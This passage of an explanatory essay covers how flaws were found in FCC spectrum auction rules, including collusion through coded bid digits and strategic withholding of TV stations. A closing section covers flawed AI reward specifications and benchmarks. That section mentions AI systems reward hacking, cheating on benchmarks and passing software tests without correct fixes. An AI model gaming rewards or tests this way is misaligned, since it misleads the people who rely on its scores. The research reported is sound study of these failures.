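The same pattern appears in more routine parts of the order. The FCC had proposed to auction "intermediate links", the frequencies that companies use to carry signals between parts of their own networks. Commenters opposed this "strenuously and almost unanimously". AT&T and others pointed out that the law covered only spectrum that subscribers use directly, and the FCC dropped the proposal. The argument was good, but the companies also had a financial interest in making it, since they would have had to pay for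 the links at auction.

Rivalry also helped expose the weakness of selling licences in sequence. McAfee and colleagues recall that most of the economists initially preferred to sell the licences one at a time, but their clients could not agree on the order. Some wanted to start with the largest markets and others with the smallest, and there were also proposals to go east to west and west to east. Each order would have given some companies more information than others by the time their most important licences came up. A company had little reason to point out the bias in its own preferred order, but its rivals had reason to do so.

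### Selling everything at once

The FCC chose a simultaneous ascending auction. In each round, companies bid on as many licences as their eligibility allows. The FCC then announces the highest bid for each licence and the minimum bid for the next round, typically 5% or 10% higher. All the licences stay open until a round passes with no new bids on any of them. A company that is outbid on one San Francisco licence can therefore switch to the other while it is still for sale.

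Nalebuff and Bulow argued that this would force companies to make too many decisions at once. They also thought prices would be hard to interpret before the auction ended, since nobody could be sure of having won anything. The FCC answered that companies would have a whole day for each round and would mostly be deciding whether to raise an existing bid. That answer seems reasonable for a company that wants a few licences, but less so for one assembling a national network.

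A harder problem was that bidders would prefer to wait. If bidding stays open until everyone stops, a company loses little by holding back, watching what its rivals will pay, and bidding at the end. If every company does this, there are no bids to watch. The FCC also worried that an existing wireless company might keep raising its bids on cheap licences just to delay the sale of valuable ones to new competitors.

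Milgrom and Wilson first proposed that each company must hold the highest bid or make a new bid on at least one licence in every round. This was too weak, because a company that wanted 100 licences could still bid on one at a time. In their reply comments they proposed a stricter activity rule. A company would declare how much it might want to buy and pay a deposit in proportion. If it bid on too little, it would lose the right to bid on the rest.

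The suggested deposit was two cents per megahertz of bandwidth for each person covered, so a 30-megahertz licence covering 10 million people would require $6 million.

In the first auctions, companies had to be active on about one-third of their declared amount in the opening stage, two-thirds in the next, and all of it in the last. A company eligible for 12 equal licences would need to be active on four, then eight, then 12. In general, if the required share is *f* and a company is active on *a* licences, it can stay eligible for no more than

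*a* / *f*.

If the company was active on only three licences in the opening stage, its eligibility would fall from 12 to nine.

A low requirement makes it easy to switch between licences, but prices can stall. Suppose ten licences are for sale and companies are eligible for 30 in total. With a one-third requirement, they can all satisfy the rule by holding one high bid on each licence, even if together they want three times as many licences as exist. A 100% requirement prevents this but makes switching difficult. McAfee and colleagues explain that this is why the requirement has to rise during the auction.

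The activity rule is good evidence that a comment period can improve a design, and the FCC's order confirms that the stricter version came in the reply comments. But the commenters didn't really discover a hidden flaw in the FCC's plan. Waiting to bid became such a serious problem only because Milgrom and Wilson wanted every licence to stay open until the end. McAfee's original design would have closed each licence separately, which put some pressure on companies to bid but made it harder to switch back later. The activity rule kept the advantages of Milgrom and Wilson's proposal while discouraging companies from waiting.

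### Making withdrawal expensive

The FCC did not want to ban withdrawals, because a company trying to buy several neighbouring licences might win only some of them and be stuck with licences worth less than it had bid. Economists call this the exposure problem. But letting bidders back out for free had just caused problems in Australia.

The solution was a penalty equal to the difference between the withdrawn bid and the eventual sale price, if the sale price was lower:

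penalty = max(0, withdrawn bid − final price).

A company that withdraws a $50 million bid owes $8 million if the licence then sells for $42 million, and nothing if it sells for $55 million. On McAfee's figures, the two Australian winners would have owed A$95 million and A$100 million under this rule. They could not have paid, which is why the FCC also required companies to pay a deposit before bidding.

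The penalty seems to have worked at least once. McAfee and colleagues describe a later auction of 30 paging licences in which a bidder tried to game the bidding for one licence, failed and withdrew. That licence then sold for much less than similar ones, but the penalty made up most of the difference.

Review caught this flaw in the sense that the FCC closed the loophole before anyone used it in the United States. But the flaw was already notorious, because the Australian scandal had broken a few months before the FCC published its proposals. The FCC's reviewers knew from that scandal what to look for, and they used the warning. Accounts of the Hundred Finance theft could have warned owners of other Compound copies in much the same way.

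### Testing rules in the laboratory

An experiment can test commenters' arguments about how people will bid. In a laboratory auction, the researcher assigns each participant a private value for each licence or package and pays winners the difference between that value and the price. Because the researcher knows all the values, they can calculate how close the result came to the best allocation.

Charles Plott and others at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) used such experiments throughout the FCC's work. Plott explains in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (1997) that the group first tested broad rules while the FCC was deciding what to adopt. They later helped develop the software and used what they had learned from experimental auctions to help manage the first real ones.

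The most contested experiments concerned package bids. NTIA submitted results from Caltech in which letting people bid on any combination of licences led to better allocations than any alternative tested, and generally raised more money than a simultaneous auction without packages. The FCC was not persuaded, and objected in its order that the experiments involved only ten bidders and 54 licences, and that even five licences in each of six areas would allow more than a billion packages. The software for a large auction of this kind did not yet exist.

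Milgrom raised a different objection, that the experimenters had assumed a package lost all its extra value if a single licence was missing. That would make package bids look more useful than they were. The criticism was fair, but he was also working for Pacific Bell on a competing design. In his book he concedes that NTIA's case was more convincing for later auctions, in which the FCC sold smaller licences. The FCC kept package bidding as an option in case the simultaneous auction failed to combine licences efficiently.

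When the FCC developed a package auction, it tested the system more aggressively. The FCC's *Auction Test Data* describes tests in 2000 and 2001 with graduate students, high-school students, companies that might bid in the real sale, and bidding robots. The graduate students earned money for finding defects in the program and for winning licences below their assigned values. According to Cybernomics' *Plans and Procedures for the Experimental Testing of the FCC Package Bidding*, the participants had "an incentive to discover and exploit any weaknesses in the system".

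Paying students to bid in trial auctions is the closest thing to a bug bounty in the history of spectrum auctions. Students have no stake in the real sale, so they gain nothing by saving a loophole for later, as a prospective bidder might during an ordinary comment period. But a student bidding for small sums over a day or two has much less reason to look for an obscure strategy than a telephone company preparing to spend billions.

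Laboratory results also help only if the people writing the rules use them. Porter and Smith (2006), in *FCC Spectrum Auction Design*, examined the strategies companies used to exploit the early rules. Giberson, in *FCC Auction Design*, quotes their remark that these strategies may have surprised the FCC and some economists but "had been observed many times in laboratory experiments". Porter and Smith are experimental economists who had long favoured package auctions, so they have some stake in this conclusion. If they are right, some of the bidders' tricks seemed unforeseeable only because the rule-writers had not used existing evidence.

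### How far to trust the designers

Most of the well-known accounts of the 1993–94 review come from people who took part in it. *Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan 1994) and *Analyzing the Airwaves Auction* (McAfee and McMillan 1996) both present the auction as "a case study in the application of economic theory". McMillan was the FCC's consultant, and his 1994 article appeared in the summer of the first sale, too early to judge the results. Milgrom's book refers to "my activity rule". Their involvement is a reason to be careful about their claims of how well the design worked. It is less of a concern for who proposed what, because the FCC's order records the main proposals and objections.

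The best evidence for the auction design is that similar licences sold for similar prices, which older designs often failed to achieve. The 30 paging licences covered five regions in each of six frequency bands, and companies assembled national coverage in four of the bands, as the designers had hoped. These results don't show that a simpler auction would have done worse, because the FCC didn't sell comparable licences in two different ways.

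Revenue is less informative because official forecasts were so far apart that the same result could look like a success or a disappointment. *Auctioning the Airwaves* cites forecasts of $1.3 billion to $5.7 billion from the Congressional Budget Office and $12.6 billion from the Office of Management and Budget.

The accounts also cover the problems the designers solved more thoroughly than those they neglected. McAfee and colleagues say that "organized conspiracy was not anticipated to be a problem". The FCC did adopt rules against collusion, and in the first auction it hid the companies' names behind ID numbers. But the companies bid from booths in the same place, so it was fairly easy to work out who was who. Klemperer (2002), one of the designers of Britain's 2000 spectrum auction, argues that in practice most auction theory matters less than discouraging collusion, predatory behaviour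 and attempts to keep rivals out.

The comments were weaker on collusion, plausibly because a bidder such as Pacific Bell gained by exposing a rule that favoured a rival such as MCI, but not by exposing one that let all the bidders pay less. Exposing such a rule would have benefited the public, but the public had no economists like Milgrom or Nalebuff on retainer. The FCC and NTIA had to represent it with a few staff and some outside advice, on a tight deadline.

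The review may also have been unusually open to new ideas. McAfee and colleagues think it helped that there was no existing auction to defend, and Milgrom adds that no telephone company had a fixed position on how to run one. Later reviews have rarely started under these conditions.

### Later consultations

In 2016 and 2017 the FCC ran an "incentive auction", in which it bought spectrum from television stations and sold it to mobile companies. To buy the spectrum, it offered each station a price and lowered it over successive rounds. Normally the price would stop falling once no channel was left for the station to stay on air. In December 2014 the FCC proposed "dynamic reserve prices", which would have let it keep lowering some of these prices anyway.

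Broadcasters objected, and economists advising a coalition of them recommended a simpler reserve price set before the first round, arguing that stations needed stronger incentives to take part. The FCC dropped dynamic reserve prices in August 2015. The broadcasters stood to gain from higher offers, but they had a point, since the FCC couldn't sell spectrum that no station was willing to give up.

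The economists' simulations were less successful as a forecast. They suggested that the FCC could buy 126 megahertz for well under what mobile companies would plausibly pay. In the real auction, stations asked about $86 billion for that amount, far more than the mobile companies offered, and the FCC eventually settled for 84 megahertz. This gap does not prove that dropping the rule was a mistake, because the simulations depended on guesses about what stations would accept. Some owners had also bought several stations, so they could raise prices by withholding supply.

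The FCC's 2026 consultation on the upper C-band concerns a much more familiar kind of auction. In 1993 commenters could still argue about whether to sell licences together or in sequence, whereas in 2026 the open questions included details such as the cap on small-business discounts. Narrow questions like this are easier to answer well, and companies can consult decades of past bidding. But narrow questions also give commenters less reason to challenge features the FCC has carried over from earlier sales.

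## Spectrum auctions after the sale: what only bidders found, and which warnings went unheeded

Companies that study draft auction rules can withhold what they find and use it once bidding starts. The FCC publishes most bids, so economists have been able to search them for flaws that its comment periods did not reveal. The best-documented flaws weakened competition between bidders, the subject on which commenters had been least helpful.

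### Messages in the last three digits

From August 1996 to January 1997 the FCC sold 1,479 licences in the DEF auction, named for the three frequency blocks on sale in each of 493 local markets. Companies could bid any whole number of dollars above the minimum, and the FCC announced every bid and bidder after each round. Many bids ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so bidders could use the last three digits to send messages at almost no cost.

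Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe a contest between US West and McLeod for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. After several rounds, US West bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod's bid of $287,000 had stood since round 24. By ending its bid in 378, US West signalled that it was punishing McLeod for bidding on Rochester. McLeod bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back, but it also bid again for Rochester, so US West bid $62,378 for another McLeod licence in Marshalltown. McLeod then let US West have Rochester for $1,059,000.

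Some companies punished rivals without using a code. NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast outbid NextWave in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where nobody had challenged NextWave for about 100 rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back at a higher price and gave up Canton.

The FCC and the Justice Department noticed the coded bids during the auction. Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Justice Department, later wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids. It looked for companies that bid in a market they had ignored for at least ten rounds, against a rival that had just outbid them elsewhere. Cramton and Schwartz checked 559 candidates by hand and confirmed 37 episodes, 23 of which used coded digits. They stress that the evidence of intent is circumstantial. They also left out ambiguous cases in which a single uncoded bid worked at once, so they may have missed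 some of the most effective threats.

Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but those six won 476 licences and about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. Estimates of what this cost the public depend heavily on the method. Cramton and Schwartz first compared the licences that companies won through threats with similar licences elsewhere, and estimated a loss of $12 million to $18 million. That is less than 1% of the more than $2 billion the auction raised.

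This method misses threats that worked without being carried out, so the paper also compares all of the six companies' purchases with those of other bidders. In the D and E blocks, the six paid an average of $2.52 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. Part of the gap is due to Sprint, which paid far more than anyone else. Adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets gives predicted prices of $3.06 and $4.41, a discount of about 31%. (The paper gives 36% in one place and 25% in another.) If signalling explained the whole discount, it saved the six companies roughly $300 million.

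The true figure is probably lower, because companies patient enough to retaliate may also be better at finding bargains. But the F block, which only smaller companies could enter and which had more competition, supports the view that signalling mattered. The six paid almost exactly the same average price as other bidders there, although a smaller discount appears after adjustment for market characteristics. Signalling seems to have worked best where a company had few rivals to scare off.

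Cramton and Schwartz don't mention anyone warning the FCC about the digits, but in earlier auctions the telephone company GTE had ended its bids with the digits that spell its name on a telephone keypad. This signature was harmless, but it showed that bidders could put messages in their bids that rivals could read.

The Justice Department sued three of the six companies in 1998, and they settled by agreeing not to signal in this way again. The FCC also introduced click-box bidding, in which companies choose from a short list of increments and can't control the last digits, and later began to hide who was bidding. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, point out that these changes make bidders' actions less visible and limit the bids they can make.

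Click-box bidding stopped companies from putting coded digits in their bids, but they could still retaliate. In the DEF auction, companies got the licence they wanted in 12 of the 23 episodes with coded digits and in seven of the 14 without, so the digits hardly affected the success rate. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, later publicized a report by the economist Rose, who argued that companies had used retaliatory bids again in an auction of advanced wireless services (AWS) licences. Hiding bidders' identities is a better remedy, because it is hard to punish a rival without knowing which bids are theirs.

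### Two bidders and ten blocks in Germany

Germany's 1999 auction shows how little bidders need in order to communicate. The government sold ten blocks of spectrum in a simultaneous ascending auction, and each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Only two bidders, Mannesmann and T-Mobil, were credible. In the first round, Mannesmann bid 18.18 million marks per megahertz for blocks 1–5 and 20 million for blocks 6–10.

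The lower bid plus 10% is almost exactly 20 million. Klemperer explains that T-Mobil understood this as a proposal to split the licences. If T-Mobil bid 20 million for the first five blocks and left the other five alone, each company would have half the spectrum at the same price. T-Mobil did so, and the auction ended after two rounds.

The signalling was easy to detect because the bids were so odd and one of T-Mobil's managers talked about them. The manager denied any agreement but said T-Mobil had "interpreted Mannesman's first bid as an offer". The cost of the split is harder to estimate because nobody knows how high the two companies would have bid. They had little reason to bid higher, since each could expect to win about half the blocks anyway.

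The American lawsuits had made signalling through bids public knowledge a year earlier, but copying the American remedy would probably not have helped. If bidders had been limited to a list of fixed increments, Mannesmann could still have made the same offer by bidding one increment more on five of the blocks. Hiding bidders' names would not have helped much either, because there were only two serious bidders. The more basic flaw was that the rules failed to attract a third bidder, or at least did not compensate for having only two.

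This is why Klemperer emphasizes collusion and entry. In Germany's next large sale, in 2000, seven companies bid for 12 blocks, and each needed at least two. When one company dropped out in round 126, the other six could have ended the auction by taking two blocks each, but all kept bidding for three. They eventually settled for two each at much higher prices. The same year, the Netherlands used a standard design that did little to attract new companies, and prices were low.

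Turkey's sale of two mobile licences in 2000 had a different kind of flaw. The government sold the licences one after the other and set the minimum price of the second equal to the winning bid for the first. One company bid more for the first licence than that licence would have been worth if a competitor held the second. Nobody would pay that much for the second, so no competitor entered the market. Minimum prices are normally a sensible protection against low bids, and a reviewer might easily have approved this one without working through what the first bidder would do. Klemperer (2002), in a paper on failed government auctions, warns that "superficially trivial distinctions between policy proposals may be economically significant".

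### Small-business discounts in the AWS-3 auction

Governments can try to attract new bidders by giving them discounts. Cramton and Schwartz recommended this as a defence against signalling, because the F block, which offered discounts to small companies, had more competition. But discounts also give large companies a reason to bid through small ones.

In the AWS-3 auction of mobile broadband licences, which ended in January 2015, companies with average annual revenues of no more than $15 million could get 25% off. Two such companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, made winning bids totalling about $13.3 billion, on which the discounts would have been worth about $3.3 billion. The satellite television company DISH Network indirectly held 85% of each company and had provided most of the money.

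The rules also let companies coordinate their bids if they disclosed the agreement beforehand, as DISH, Northstar and SNR did. The three sometimes bid on the same licence in the same round. Rivals, who couldn't see who was bidding, later complained that this had made competition look stronger than it was. Anonymity protects bidders from retaliation, but here it also made it harder for them to notice that several bids came from the same group.

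The companies had described their ownership and agreements in their applications, so the arrangement could be detected without analysing the bids. The dispute was about whether DISH controlled the two smaller companies, Northstar and SNR. In August 2015 the FCC decided that it did and refused them the discounts. They paid the full price for some licences and defaulted on the rest.

The companies went to court. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding that DISH was in control, but ruled that the FCC had not given the companies fair notice that they would have no chance to change their agreements. The FCC then let them revise the agreements, but refused the discounts again in 2020. The same court upheld that decision in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

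This type of abuse was familiar long before 2015. Large companies had backed discount bidders in several earlier auctions. The FCC tightened its rules in 2006, but a court struck down part of the change in 2010. The flaw therefore survived mainly because the FCC had trouble writing a rule that excluded front companies without excluding small companies that needed outside investors.

In July 2015 the FCC prohibited most joint bidding agreements and introduced caps on discounts, including the $25 million cap that it sought comment on again in 2026. Under that cap, Northstar and SNR could have claimed at most $50 million between them. A cap is cruder than a test of who controls a company, but it limits the loss when the test fails, as a withdrawal limit would in a lending protocol.

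### Withholding television stations

In the incentive auction of 2016–17, the FCC had to find a channel for every television station that refused the falling price it offered. An owner of several stations could gain by refusing to sell one, because that station would take up a channel and increase the FCC's need to buy the others.

*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Three stations are worth 100, 300 and 500 to their owners, only one can stay on the air, and the price starts at 900. One company owns the two cheaper stations. If everyone bids honestly, the third station withdraws when the price falls to 500, and the FCC buys the other two at that price. The company makes a profit of 400 on one station and 200 on the other.

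If the company withdraws its station worth 300 at the start, the only channel is taken. The FCC has to buy the other two stations at 900 each, and the company makes 800 on the one it sells. With stations of equal weight in the auction, withholding one to sell another pays when

*P* − *p* > *p* − *v*,

where *P* is the price after withholding, *p* is the price with honest bidding, and *v* is the value of the withheld station. Here the company gains 400 on the station it sells and gives up 200 on the one it keeps. The FCC buys two stations either way, but its bill rises from 1,000 to 1,800.

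Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the values of 1,670 stations and simulated bidding in the real auction with and without withholding. In the simulations, withholding raised total payments by 42.4% at the FCC's first target of 126 megahertz and by 13.5% at the 84 megahertz it eventually cleared. The smaller increase required owners to withhold only about 29 stations. Owners with a single station in a market gained nearly as much as the others, because they received the higher prices too.

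The percentages are more useful than the simulated dollar amounts, because the model predicted payments of $2.8 billion at 84 megahertz but the FCC paid $10.1 billion. When the researchers used the real list of participating stations, the increase fell to 9.8%. Applying 9.8% and 13.5% to the real payments suggests that withholding cost roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. This calculation is crude, and Doraszelski and colleagues think their main estimates are probably too low because they don't account for owners with stations in neighbouring markets. Most of the cost was a transfer from taxpayers to station owners, because withholding did not much change which stations sold.

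The FCC first planned to keep the bids secret but later released them, which allowed a more direct test. *Supply Reduction in the Broadcast Incentive Auction* (Aperjis, Ausubel and Baranov, 2019), a preliminary paper, compares the prices at which stations dropped out with their later sale prices. The investment firm OTA Broadcasting had bought 11 stations in Pittsburgh for $8.6 million. It sold five in the auction for $73.9 million and withdrew the other six at prices totalling about $273 million. Soon afterwards it sold five of those six for $275,000 in total and apparently let the last licence lapse.

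OTA may have accepted a low price to finish the sale before the end of the tax year, but that can't plausibly explain a thousandfold difference. Other owners also seem to have withdrawn some stations to raise the price of others. In the first round, when prices were highest, 6.4% of stations that would interfere with another station entered by the same bidder dropped out, compared with 1.2% of the rest. Central Michigan University withdrew four of its five stations in that round, presumably to raise the price of the fifth.

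### The warning in the FCC's own documents

The design team had considered this flaw four years before the auction. Milgrom, Ausubel and colleagues (2012), in *Incentive Auction Rules Option and Discussion*, wrote that an owner of multiple stations would have little scope to game the auction, "provided that the bidder does not own a sizeable number of stations" in one area. The FCC published this document with its *Expanding the Economic and Innovation Opportunities of Spectrum Through Incentive Auctions* (2012) and invited comments until 21 December, so anyone who read it carefully could see both the danger and the assumption meant to contain it.

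The assumption soon failed. OTA bought its Pittsburgh stations in May 2013, eight months after the team submitted its proposal. The FCC normally limited a company to two stations in a market, but that rule was meant to protect competition for advertising and did not cover low-power stations. As with Balancer's rounding, nobody checked whether the written condition still held. Ausubel, one of the four designers, later co-wrote the paper that exposed OTA's bidding.

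Station owners commented mostly on matters other than the risk that an owner with several stations in one city could push up the price. Next TV's *Station Coalition Warns FCC Against Lowballing Spectrum* reports that a group representing more than 40 stations feared the FCC would keep payments low. TV Technology's *FCC Receives 80 Incentive Spectrum Auction Reply Comments* describes owners asking for compensation for the cost of changing channels and for better protection of their coverage. These requests were reasonable, but an owner who could push up the price had nothing to gain by asking the FCC to prevent it.

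From 2011, newspapers and trade publications reported that speculators were buying stations, and in 2014 a member of Congress asked the FCC about it. Their main worry was that these investors would resell the stations at a profit, which would not in itself raise the price. The FCC welcomed the investors because it feared that sentimental owners, such as churches and colleges, would refuse to take part. About 54% of independently owned stations took part, compared with 40% of those owned by chains.

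The focus on speculators also made the problem look smaller than it was. Three investment firms bought 48 stations, only about 4% of the stations that belonged to chains. Most chains had existed for years, so most of the opportunity to withhold stations would have remained even if speculators had been kept out.

Doraszelski and colleagues first published their analysis when the auction was already under way, too late to affect the rules. They propose that an owner who withholds a station should also have to withhold any of its other stations that score higher on the FCC's measure of population served and interference caused. This would stop owners from holding back a minor station to raise the price of a major one. In the simulations, the rule removes 71% to 89% of the extra cost. They don't address whether the FCC would have had the legal power to impose it, a question that could have been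 raised during a comment period.

### What theory had already described

Economists had understood the motive for exploiting most of these flaws for decades. Robert Wilson, who later helped design the FCC's activity rule, showed in 1979 that bidders for several units can gain by holding back some of their demand. Sellers with several stations can gain in the same way by withholding some of them.

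An example in Cramton and Schwartz shows why bidders in an open auction are so tempted to split the items instead of competing. Two bidders each want two identical items, and neither knows the other's value, which could be anything from $0 to $100 per item. Suppose one values each item at $80. If both settle for one item at the start, that bidder gets something worth $80 for nothing. Trying to win both items would bring an average profit of only $64, because the bidder would have to outlast the other and pay, for each item, the price at which the other quit. The other bidder faces the same choice, so both do better by settling immediately.

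Such a theory predicts that bidders will look for ways to divide the licences, but it doesn't say how they will communicate. The separation looks roughly like this:

| Case | Already described beforehand | Apparently not anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| DEF auction | Bidders gain by holding back demand | Coded digits as a way to threaten rivals |
| Germany, 1999 | Signalling through bids, from the American case | A 10% minimum increment as a way to propose a split |
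| Turkey, 2000 | Companies will pay to keep out rivals | A minimum price that let the first winner do so |
| AWS-3 | Large companies bidding through small partners | Discounts of more than $3 billion |
| Incentive auction | Withholding by owners of several stations | The number of stations owners would hold in one area |

Some entries in the right-hand column may only reflect gaps in the public record, since a bidder who had spotted the method would have kept quiet. Still, in every row someone knew the general danger before the auction. The most useful reviewer would have been someone paid to work out a specific way to profit from that danger under the draft rules, as the FCC later asked students to do in its package-bidding tests.

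### Repairs between auctions

A flaw in auction rules can be exploited only during a sale, so the FCC could study the DEF bids and discuss new rules without worrying that somebody would exploit the old ones in the meantime. A DeFi protocol is exposed every day, so attackers can read a warning and act before the owners finish a repair, as happened at Balancer in 2023.

Repairs rarely help with the sale that exposed the flaw. Euler recovered its money from a thief, but the FCC could not reopen the DEF auction and ask US West to pay more for Rochester. AWS-3 was a partial exception because the FCC decided who was eligible for discounts after the bidding. This gave it a second chance to catch the abuse, but led to eight years of litigation.

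Repairs also took longer than in DeFi. SushiSwap's developers secured their auction within hours, and Compound's voters needed nine days to fix their reward rules. The FCC introduced click-box bidding in October 1997, nine months after the DEF auction ended. That April, it had held another sale under the old rules, already knowing about the flaw. The sale was expected to raise $1.8 billion and raised less than $14 million, though collusion was at most part of the reason.

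A new rule protects only the auctions that adopt it. Germany ran its 1999 sale without a defence against signalling, much as Sonne ran a copy of Compound's code after the theft from Hundred Finance. Economists now have a promising remedy for withholding in the incentive auction, but the FCC has not held a second television buyback in which to try it.

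## Who has found the flaws in AI reward specifications

An AI system in training can exploit a flaw in its reward specification without reading the specification, unlike bidders in a spectrum auction, who could study the rules for weeks first. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a system that exploits a flaw once by accident can learn to do it repeatedly. Readers have still found many flaws in published specifications, including some that no trained system had revealed.

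### How a reward specification works

The simplest kind of specification is a formula, called a reward function, that gives a number at each step of a task. The system learns to maximize the total,

*G* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ,

where *R*ₙ is the reward at the last step. For example, a designer might reward a robot for reaching towards a cube, lifting it and holding it up. The reward for reaching is there because a robot that earned nothing until it lifted the cube might never stumble on the right movements. But suppose each step near the cube earns 1 point, while a successful lift earns 50 and ends the attempt. A robot that hovers beside the cube for 100 steps then earns 100 points, more than one that lifts it promptly.

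Language models usually learn from many tasks with automatic tests, such as tests of the code a model writes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes other automatic tests, such as comparing an answer with a known one or checking that a database ended up in the right state.

Developers can use a grading model, a second AI model that scores the answers of the first, to judge qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as the tone of a conversation. They also write principles for how the model should behave, which people or grading models can use to judge its answers. A test can pass bad work, a grading model can give high scores for qualities nobody meant to reward, and a set of principles can omit an important case.

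### Driving rewards that preferred a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to reward functions from 19 published papers on AI drivers. In one check, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, which almost anyone would prefer. They could calculate the total reward for both cars under nine of the reward functions, and the crashing car scored higher under seven of those.

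The other two failed a stricter check, which asks how likely a trip must be to succeed before driving is worth as much as staying parked. If *p* is that probability, then

*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash).

Suppose staying parked earns 0, a successful trip earns 10 and a crash earns -90. Then *p*, the success rate at which driving and staying parked score equally, is 0.9, so a car that crashed on nearly one trip in ten would still score higher by driving. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would outscore staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States does. This standard is fair for all but one of the nine, which came from a paper about a racing game.

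Readers found these flaws with arithmetic, without training a model. Peer reviewers had presumably read the same papers, but they were probably more interested in the learning methods than in the rewards. The checks would also have been hard to repeat from the papers alone. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its task and reward, and they had to ask the other nine papers' authors for details.

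Training had exposed a different set of flaws. All eight design teams that described their process had trained a car, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and tried again. Knox and colleagues think they saw no catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars' behaviour because a designer would have noticed and removed them. But watching a car drive reveals only the flaws that car has learned to exploit. A reward that scores a crash above staying parked can go unnoticed because the test car happens to drive tolerably, then cause trouble when someone trains a car for longer or in another way.

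Later researchers tried to make such checks easier. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and judged it impractical to look for unintended incentives by hand in such a complex task. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how closely the preferences implied by a reward function match a person's. The metric makes the comparison between the crash and the parked car more systematic, but somebody still has to think of the situations to compare and state their preferences accurately.

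### Experts who missed their own mistakes

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a very small game. A creature moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning method and set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

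Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted rewards that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts of the grid, mainly because they ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst from worst to best and forgot that the creature would collect the reward again at every step. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, which seemed reasonable for a halfway stage. But with that reward, the creature's best strategy was to stand by the water and drink for the rest of the game.

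Participants could train creatures and see the results, but this often didn't reveal the mistake, because the food and water moved each time and 25 of the 30 rewards worked when the two were close together. Booth and colleagues found the failures by calculating the best strategy for every layout. That can be done on a grid of 16 or 36 squares but not for a language model.

The study suggests that people who understand the mathematics can overlook it when they choose reward values. It doesn't show how often a professional team would make such mistakes, because nearly all the participants were students and nobody else checked their work. Further editing also made some rewards worse. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard learning method.

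AI models can now write and revise reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several systems that do this and notes that their rewards typically produce much higher scores than human-written ones. But the scores can be misleading. The paper examined 67 controllers trained to make simulated humanoid robots walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own published reward, and human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally.

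A trained system had exposed the flaw. The researchers then confirmed that the fault lay in the published reward by writing two simple controllers by hand, which scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. The raters were two of the researchers, but few people would call either movement walking.

In another task, a robot earned a high published reward for scratching a patient's itch, even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, so a person or grading model watching a recording could easily miss this. The raters' judgements of success correlated well with the official scores on simple tasks such as pressing a button (0.78), but poorly on tasks that involve caring for a patient (0.36).

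### Faulty tests that experts had approved

For language models, most of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, collections of tasks that measure ability. Benchmarks use the same kinds of tasks and tests as training, but a model earns no reward for its benchmark score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) makes this distinction and treats cheating on a benchmark as evidence of habits learned in training. Unlike a faulty training reward, a faulty benchmark doesn't change the model, though it misleads people about what the model can do. The error rates below are therefore only a rough guide to error rates in training rewards.

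Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents with a checklist they had compiled from earlier studies and their own experience. Seven had faults in how they scored results, and seven had faults in their tasks. On a test of airline customer service, an agent that did nothing succeeded at 38% of the tasks and beat one that used GPT-4o. The benchmark included some impossible requests, and its scoring counted an empty reply as a correct refusal. On another benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing a single task.

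These were successes for outside readers, who could inspect the benchmarks because the designers had published them. But the successes came rather late, when leading AI companies were already using many of the benchmarks to report progress.

SWE-bench Verified had much more review before release. Each task gives a model a real software problem, and hidden tests check whether the model has fixed it without breaking anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three independently judging each one, and kept 500.

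OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. The company chose 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, each of which three experts had previously approved. At least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are therefore seriously faulty.

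Most of the faulty tests rejected correct work. Some required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others tested for features that the description left out. A reviewer could easily miss these faults because the official solution passes the tests. The second group of engineers used the models' repeated failures to decide where to look, much as outside experts used an attacker's transactions to work out which part of Euler's code to read.

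In training, a test that rejects good work would give a model no reward for solving the problem as described, but it is not in itself an exploitable flaw. Other faults in the same benchmark let bad work through. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed the tests for 5.2% of its problems without producing a correct fix.

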